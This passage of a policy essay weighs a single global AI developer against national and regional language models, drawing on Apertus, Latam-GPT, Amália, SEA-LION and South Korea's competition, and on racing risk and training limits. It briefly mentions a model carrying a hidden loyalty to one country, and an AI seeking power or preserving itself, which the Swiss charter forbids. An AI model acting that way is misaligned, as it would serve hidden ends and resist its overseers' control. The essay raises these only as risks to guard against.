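The ability to leave also gives a customer bargaining power. If a ministry values a developer's school model at $50 million a year and has no alternative, the developer can charge almost that much. Suppose a rival then offers a slightly worse model, worth $45 million to the ministry, for $10 million. The ministry would gain $35 million by switching, so the first developer cannot charge more than $15 million. The same reasoning applies to other terms, such as a promise to consult Azerbaijani teachers before changing a default. A threat to switch is more credible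 when the two models are more alike, so convergence helps the customer here. The advantage would disappear if the developers agreed their terms with each other.

Several developers can also expose one another's mistakes. If two models are each wrong on 10% of factual questions and their errors are independent, the second will be right on nine out of ten questions the first gets wrong, and the disagreement will alert users. If they share 60% of their errors, the second will be right on only four out of ten. Current models' errors are far from independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

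A second developer would still be useful for checking the first developer's system, because its engineers would know how a model can go wrong. They could look for a hidden loyalty to one country, the kind of fault MacAskill wants the constitution to rule out. Outsiders who had never trained a large model would find this much harder.

That expertise is difficult to keep without practice. American weapons factories stopped making a material code-named Fogbank around 1989. When engineers needed it again in the 2000s to refurbish warheads, the records were incomplete, most of the experienced staff had gone, and learning to make it properly again took years. A people that gave up training large models for a generation might still have the legal right to resume but no longer know how. Training smaller models would preserve part of the skill, but many countries would find the cost hard to justify.

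These benefits require only a few independent centres, and MacAskill's project could secure some of the benefits by hiring several companies to do the training. But if the same project paid all the companies, a dissatisfied country would have no independent alternative. Even with five fully independent centres, nearly all the world's peoples would still use a model built by someone else, and choosing a supplier falls well short of directing the development of their own culture.

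### Bengio's network and Hui's many technologies

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, has proposed an arrangement between a monopoly and open competition. In "AI and Catastrophic Risk" (2023), he called for a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several democracies, working under shared international oversight on defences against dangerous AI. He prefers several laboratories to one because an effort that relied on a single laboratory could fail if that laboratory's government turned authoritarian or its approach to safety proved mistaken.

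Bengio's reasons concern security and the concentration of power, so his plan does not depend on the laboratories having different values. It would meet some of the cultural objector's demands, because it would keep expertise in several countries and let laboratories check one another. But its purpose is defensive research, and a laboratory that only studied rogue AI would not give Azerbaijani schools another model to use. The laboratories would also be in democracies, which might share many of the assumptions the objector complains about.

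For the Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui, having many laboratories would not be enough if they were all similar. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he rejects the idea that technology is one universal thing that some peoples have developed further than others. He uses the word "cosmotechnics" for the way a technology joins a picture of the universe to a moral order. His examples include Chinese medicine, which uses the same ideas to describe the body, the seasons and a well-ordered life. He worries that modern technology has spread one such picture everywhere, and argues for what he later called "technodiversity".

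By this standard, Haslett and colleagues' 20 models are closer to 20 copies of one technology than to two national traditions. All are large language models built to answer whatever anyone asks. Training such a model on more Confucian text would change what it wrote about parents, but not the assumption that a person with a family problem should consult a machine. Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser uses standard methods, but its work is perhaps closer to Hui's idea because Māori guardians control the recordings and so help to determine what the technology is.

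Hui's argument is suggestive but hard to turn into a rule. It is unclear how different two systems must be to count as different technologies, and a government could use the idea to present ordinary censorship as a national cosmology. Hui warns against turning his argument into nationalism. The argument also gives little support to rival frontier projects, because small tools for particular communities would fit it better than another trillion-dollar language model. MacAskill's training limit would allow such tools.

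### The danger of racing

Defenders of a single developer reply that every additional developer makes a catastrophe more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out the logic in a mathematical model where several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, and more care reduces the chance of disaster but slows the team down. Adding teams can increase the danger, and so can hostility between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's progress.

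Even without a race, more projects mean more chances for something to go wrong. If one centre has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five independent centres each have the same chance, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Checking one another's work might help, but it would have to cut each centre's risk by about four-fifths, to 0.4%, to bring the total back to 2%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities. A single developer might also become careless because nobody outside it was competent to criticise it.

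Companies already feel this pressure. In a statement issued after it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, OpenAI argues that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". It adds that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared safety standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind. OpenAI is a competitor with an interest in this position, but its two observations are consistent, because competition can protect customers and still penalise a developer that stops to check its work.

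Shared standards would make several centres workable only if inspectors could verify that each was complying, and five centres are harder to inspect than one. But developers race only if finishing first brings an advantage, and most of what the cultural objector wants from rivals, such as an alternative to switch to and someone to bargain with, does not require them to be at the frontier. A treaty could let several centres train models up to a common ceiling and leave anything more dangerous to the single developer.

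MacAskill's draft already permits this on paper, but the objector could reasonably ask for enough chips to make the permission usable. A permitted model might still be far behind the shared one, which is a weakness of this compromise. If the rival in the ministry's case still cost $10 million but were worth $20 million instead of $45 million, the first developer could charge $40 million instead of $15 million. The bargaining power of a country outside the project would therefore depend on where the safety experts set the ceiling.

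## What national and regional models have achieved, and at what cost

Several governments have paid for their own models, all far smaller than frontier models. Their experience gives some idea of what a people could build below a training ceiling.

| Model | Builder | Starting point | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (2025) | Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Random weights | About 6 million chip-hours |
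| Latam-GPT (2026) | Chile's national AI centre, with some 60 institutions in 15 countries | Meta's Llama 3.1 | $550,000, plus donated computing |
| SEA-LION (since 2023) | AI Singapore, a national research programme | Random weights at first, then American and Chinese models | Part of a S$70 million programme |
| Amália (2026) | Five Portuguese universities and institutes | EuroLLM, a European model | €5.5 million, rising to €7 million by 2027 |

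### Training from scratch or building on Llama

The Swiss team trained Apertus from scratch. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger of the model's two versions has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. The team excluded every website that had blocked a major AI crawler, including copies of the site from earlier years. Respecting these refusals reduced the main English collection from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, a fairly small loss.

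Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) had much less money for Latam-GPT, which it launched in February 2026. Diario Financiero's *Esta semana debuta LatamGPT, el primer modelo de lenguaje creado en Chile* (2026) puts the direct funding at $550,000, mostly from a regional development bank and CENIA itself. CENIA took Llama 3.1, which also has 70 billion weights, and continued its pretraining on 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English. Libraries, archives and universities supplied much of the text, and Computer Weekly's *Latam-GPT* reports that CENIA obtained it under explicit permissions and licences. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier for continued pretraining, the computing would have cost about $220,000, but Amazon provided credits for it. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 on some 15 trillion tokens, so CENIA's text makes up about 2% of the model's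 training data.

In 2023, AI Singapore used the Swiss method, training small models from scratch for Southeast Asian languages with a tokenizer designed for them. Later versions of SEA-LION use the Chilean method, continuing the training of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The later models are stronger, but AI Singapore gave up its own tokenizer and its choice of pretraining text to build them.

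Portugal presented Amália on 1 July 2026. Diário de Notícias' *IA Amália já está disponível em código aberto* reports that it has 9 billion weights and that the government plans a version with 22 billion. The team started from EuroLLM and added text from the national archive of Portuguese websites. Sábado's *Amália* (2026) praises this choice partly because it reduces "contamination" by Brazilian Portuguese. Yet Renascença's *Amália. Modelo de linguagem IA em português apresentado este mês* (2026) reports that the education minister hopes every Portuguese-speaking country will use and improve the model. Brazil has about 20 times Portugal's population, and Brazilians who used Amália could object to it for the same reason Portugal objects to American models.

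### South Korea's rule on what counts as Korean

South Korea had to decide how much of a national model could come from abroad. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete to build a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. The rules required the teams to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, for fine-tuning overseas models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*. The dispute had mainly been about an encoder, the component that turns images into numbers, which Naver had taken from Alibaba's Qwen. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports that the ministry then reopened one place, but that Naver said it would neither reapply nor object.

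By this rule, Latam-GPT, Amália and the current SEA-LION would not count as their builders' own. The rule is a reasonable test of whether a country's engineers could carry on if foreign companies stopped releasing models, but a poor test of whose values a model has, because separately trained models can still end up with similar values.

Apertus's pretraining would pass the Korean rule, but its builders relied on foreign models when they trained its values. For disputed moral and political questions, they wrote an 11-article Swiss AI Charter that draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to score possible answers against the charter from 1 to 9, then trained Apertus towards the highest-ranked answers. For less controversial questions, they used a scoring model that a Chinese company had built on Llama.

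This may not matter much if Qwen applied the charter faithfully, but the evidence for that is thin. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the judge on answers that Qwen itself had made progressively worse, which tests whether it can recognise a bad answer, not whether it can recognise one that reflects Swiss values. They also surveyed 163 Swiss residents and found 97.3% agreement with the charter, or about 91% when people who were neutral or unsure are included. A bigger problem is that people in most countries would support several of the articles, such as those on clear writing, verified facts and courtesy. The survey had no comparison group outside Switzerland, so it shows that Swiss people find the charter acceptable but not that the charter is distinctively Swiss.

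Usefulness decided the second round of the Korean competition. Four teams took part, including Motif, a start-up that had won the reopened place. The ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks and 35 and 25 for assessments by experts and users, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability, while its rivals scored between 31 and 37. The ministry eliminated Motif anyway because it did worse on usability and applicability. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026), but at the end of September the ministry still listed the other three as its remaining teams. The ministry had praised one of the three for its Korean and another for its links to a Korean web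 portal and a Korean chip company, but none of its published reasons concerned Korean values.

In the last round, due in February 2027, the ministry will choose two winners from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) reports that the winners will have the first chance to join a separate frontier project worth about 5 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion).

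### Whether local models know more about home

The Apertus team tested its Swiss model on SwitzerlandQA, a set of questions about Switzerland in English and the country's four national languages. The model scored lower than a Chinese one.

| Model | Developer's country | Correct answers on SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | United States | 68.6% |
| Apertus-8B | Switzerland | 62.1% |
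| Apertus-70B | Switzerland | 60.2% |

This was partly a choice, because the team had collected Swiss texts but kept them out of pretraining to make the process "as neutral as possible". The team suggests adding them when adapting the model later. Even so, the two foreign models knew more about Switzerland without any special effort by their developers, presumably because they had learned more from the web in general.

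The results for Latin America are mixed. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, a 2026 paper, used a public database to write questions about the region's culture. GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model, answered 81.5% correctly when asked in Spanish about Spanish-speaking Latin America, but 88.0% when asked about Spain. This supports CENIA's complaint that global models know the region less well, although one set of questions may be harder than the other. In the same paper, PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better than GPT-4.1-mini.

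Rodrigo Durán, manager of Latam-GPT's developer, CENIA, said the model is weaker at complex reasoning but more accurate on Latin American culture and public policy, according to La Tercera's *LatamGPT*. This is plausible for a model trained on court records and library collections from the region, but it is the developer's assessment of its own product.

The evidence from Portugal is similarly limited. Renascença cites a technical report by the project team in which Amália did best in European Portuguese among the models compared. The government claims, according to ECO's *Modelo de IA Amália continua reservado a investigadores* (2026), that Amália performs well against open models. Neither is a claim that it beats the best commercial systems, which most Portuguese people would otherwise use.

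In South Korea, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored below DeepSeek and Qwen on expert knowledge in Korean, according to 이. LG released an improved version, K-EXAONE 2.5, in November 2026 but did not publish its scores on Korean tests. It also cut the number of supported languages from ten to two, Korean and English. The company wanted better results on general tasks, and its own tests suggest it got them.

So the case for national models cannot rest on a general claim that they know more about their countries. They are most likely to have an advantage where the material is not on the web, as with Te Hiku Media's recordings of Māori speakers. These tests also measure factual knowledge. A model could know less than Qwen about Azerbaijani history and still give advice about an elderly parent that Azerbaijanis found more sensible, but nobody has yet convincingly compared national and frontier models on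 such advice.

### What a training limit would allow

The simple rule of about six operations per weight per token, used earlier for continued pretraining, also applies to a full training run. Two of the six go on making the prediction and four on working out the corrections. The total is therefore

operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

For the larger Apertus model, this gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also counted steps the simple rule leaves out and got 6.74 × 10^24. MacAskill's proposed limit of 10^27 is 148 times their figure.

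| Training | Weights | Tokens | Operations | How many would fit under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, larger version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 159 |
| Latam-GPT, continued pretraining only | 70 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 7,900 |
| Amália, pretraining of its base | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 4,600 |

The Swiss team estimates that it could repeat the main run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. A run at the limit would take the same chips more than 36 years. The original run used around 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $15 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. A run at the limit on the same hardware would cost about $2.2 billion.

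Even the largest Korean models probably fall within the limit. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion weights. Even if LG used all of them for every token, it could train on 222 trillion tokens, almost 15 times the number used to train Apertus, before it needed approval. Under a monopoly on frontier training, countries could therefore still build cultural models of the kind they have built so far.

A training limit would forbid some of what countries want next. South Korea's 5 trillion won could pay for more than 10^27 operations at the price above, if its project spent most of the money on computing. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has warned that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could become much wider. Bae also argued that many industries need cheaper, specialised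 models. A training limit would not affect those models, but frontier models would need approval from the project MacAskill proposes. South Korea would be one of the founders under MacAskill's plan, so it could vote on whether to approve its own project, but it could not decide alone.

The single developer might also lower the limit. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, close to some past estimates. A limit meant to keep the most dangerous models out of reach would have to fall at the same rate, and after about four and a half years it would reach the number of operations Apertus used. This would not ban cultural models, because by then a developer could build a model as good as Apertus with 1/148 of the original computation, as far below the limit as before. But permitted models would stay at roughly today's level while the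 shared model improved. If the single developer lowered the limit faster than methods improved, it would begin to forbid models that countries can build now. A treaty could prevent this by guaranteeing a minimum permitted level of ability.

Access to chips and open models may matter more than the limit. Switzerland, Chile, Singapore and Portugal are not among MacAskill's nine founders, so they would have to join before they could buy frontier chips. Three of the four projects also depend on weights that someone else released. A small country could legally keep training an open model, but it would have no recent model to train if the companies that now publish them stopped competing. Apertus is useful here because its builders released everything needed to reproduce it, including training code and intermediate versions.

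### Who would use a weaker model

A model affects a culture only if people use it, and two of the four projects do not offer the public a chatbot. CENIA lacked the infrastructure to run one for millions of people, and released Latam-GPT for others to build on. Paulo Dimas, who speaks for the Portuguese project, has said repeatedly that Amália is not a ChatGPT. Ordinary users will use these models only through other products, whose makers may prefer a stronger model. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) describes how developers will build on the regional model only if users switch to it, while users will switch only if the products built on it are better.

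South Korea plans to make its service free and require it to use mostly Korean models. SK Telecom, Kakao and KT are due to launch versions of the service on 15 December 2026. Bae told the cabinet that the project had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026). According to IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能*, at least half of each service's model use must go to the group's own Korean models and at least another 30% to those of other Korean companies. The groups may use foreign models for the rest, but without state funding.

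IT之家 also reports that the main Korean models scored between 8 and 14 on a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index in early December, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66. (Motif's 47 in August came from an older version, so it is not comparable with these scores.) The minister's 90% and the index scores could both be accurate, because the minister was describing whole services, which can include some foreign models and government information. But no one can check the 90% unless the ministry publishes which services it compared and on what tasks.

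A quota like this works differently from France's quota for songs. A French listener who wants foreign music can hear it on the same station an hour later, but someone who asks the Korean service for help with a contract may get a worse contract. People may accept lower quality for everyday questions because the service is free, and keep a foreign subscription for difficult work. They would then encounter Korean defaults in many ordinary conversations, which is most of what a cultural objector wants. The country would still depend on foreign systems for its hardest tasks.

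Chile has launched a regional model and also signed an agreement with a foreign supplier. When President Gabriel Boric launched Latam-GPT, he said the region was defending "our identity, our right to exist", according to Radio Universidad de Chile's *Gobierno lanza Latam-GPT, el primer gran modelo de lenguaje abierto* (2026). José Antonio Kast succeeded him a month later. On 17 November 2026, Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum with OpenAI to train civil servants and bring AI into public administration. El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reports that the first phase is free, but public bodies will later have to pay for any specific projects they want.

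The two routes are formally compatible. The government says the agreement is not binding or exclusive and does not commit it to buying anything. OpenAI describes help with administration, skills and start-ups, and does not mention adapting the model's values or its Spanish. Chile could use OpenAI's model to process forms and Latam-GPT to teach regional history. The risk is that the state will settle on OpenAI's model during the free phase, before the regional model has a chance. Infobae's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026) reports that a joint task force of ministry and company representatives will set the priorities, and that Gael Yeomans, an opposition deputy, objected that a supplier would be helping to define the state's needs before any public tender. She also asked for the text of the agreement, which the government had not published. Her concerns are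 about procurement and personal data, but they apply to culture too, because officials who learn to do their work with one model will probably want to keep it.

Companies that sell computing have a financial interest in encouraging national models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has told governments since at least 2024 that a country's data contains its culture and that each country should produce its own AI. LG opened K-EXAONE 2.5 to the public at an Nvidia event in Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026), and the Korean government is supplying the three remaining teams with about 1,000 Nvidia chips. In Chile, the University of Tarapacá spent around $5 million on an Nvidia cluster that will train later versions of Latam-GPT, nine times the direct funding for the first version. Nvidia is paid whether or not anyone uses the models.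 The cultural argument may still be right, but a ministry has good reason to ask for independent tests before it buys.

### Regional consortia, pooled computing and reserved powers

Several arrangements between a single developer and a separate model for every people would share the costs and leave some decisions local. Regional consortia already exist. Brookings suggests that countries could share Latam-GPT as a base and each add small corrections to its weights, such as for Argentine legal documents or Mexican school curricula. In Southeast Asia, Indonesian companies have gone further and built their own model, Sahabat-AI, on a version of SEA-LION.

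A people can make itself heard more easily in a consortium than in a worldwide project, but a consortium's decisions are still made centrally. El Español's *Latam GPT se hace realidad* (2026) reports that CENIA calls including Indigenous languages an ethical and technical priority but has left them to later versions. Its manager told Brookings that representing the region's full diversity would probably take at least a decade. A Mapuche speaker might reasonably see little difference between waiting for a developer in Santiago and waiting for one in San Francisco, although she can at least vote in Chile.

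Countries could also pool computing and train separately. Portugal did this on a small scale when it trained Amália on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona, which it accessed through a European network. Training a separate model the size of Apertus for each of 195 countries would take 1.3 × 10^27 operations, about a third more than one run at MacAskill's limit. At $15 million each, the computing would cost $2.9 billion, or 0.3% of the trillion dollars he expects the largest run to cost. A single developer could offer a separate run to every country and to some peoples without a state, and still check each one.

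Money for chips would not be enough, though. Amália needed more than 60 researchers and students, and many countries have neither that many specialists nor trillions of tokens in their own languages. Pooled computing would be more valuable to groups that already had good material and people to work on it. They could apply for larger runs while others shared a regional model. Pooling would suit countries that want a model they can keep if the shared one is withdrawn, but it would not give them one of comparable strength.

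Each people would get a stronger model by post-training a shared base for itself. The developer would keep the safety rules, and members would control cultural matters through their own charters and judges. Apertus is a working example of the technical part, because its team kept Swiss texts out of the base and added the charter afterwards. Another country could train the same base on a different charter, and could use local raters instead of Qwen to judge whether the answers fit.

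The treaty would have to define which matters are cultural, and the Swiss charter shows how hard that is. Its article on human agency forbids the AI from seeking power or trying to preserve itself, a ban any safety body would want to control. The same article requires the AI to support people's independence in making decisions. The Swiss may see that as a safeguard against relying too much on a machine, but in a family that expects a daughter to follow her parents' advice, it could lead the AI to side with her against them. A member state might therefore claim the clause as a cultural matter. If the developer kept the whole article, it would decide how much independence a daughter should have, but a member state given the whole article could weaken the ban on power-seeking, which protects everyone. The drafters would have to divide the article clause by clause, and would still need someone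 to settle disputes over the independence clause.
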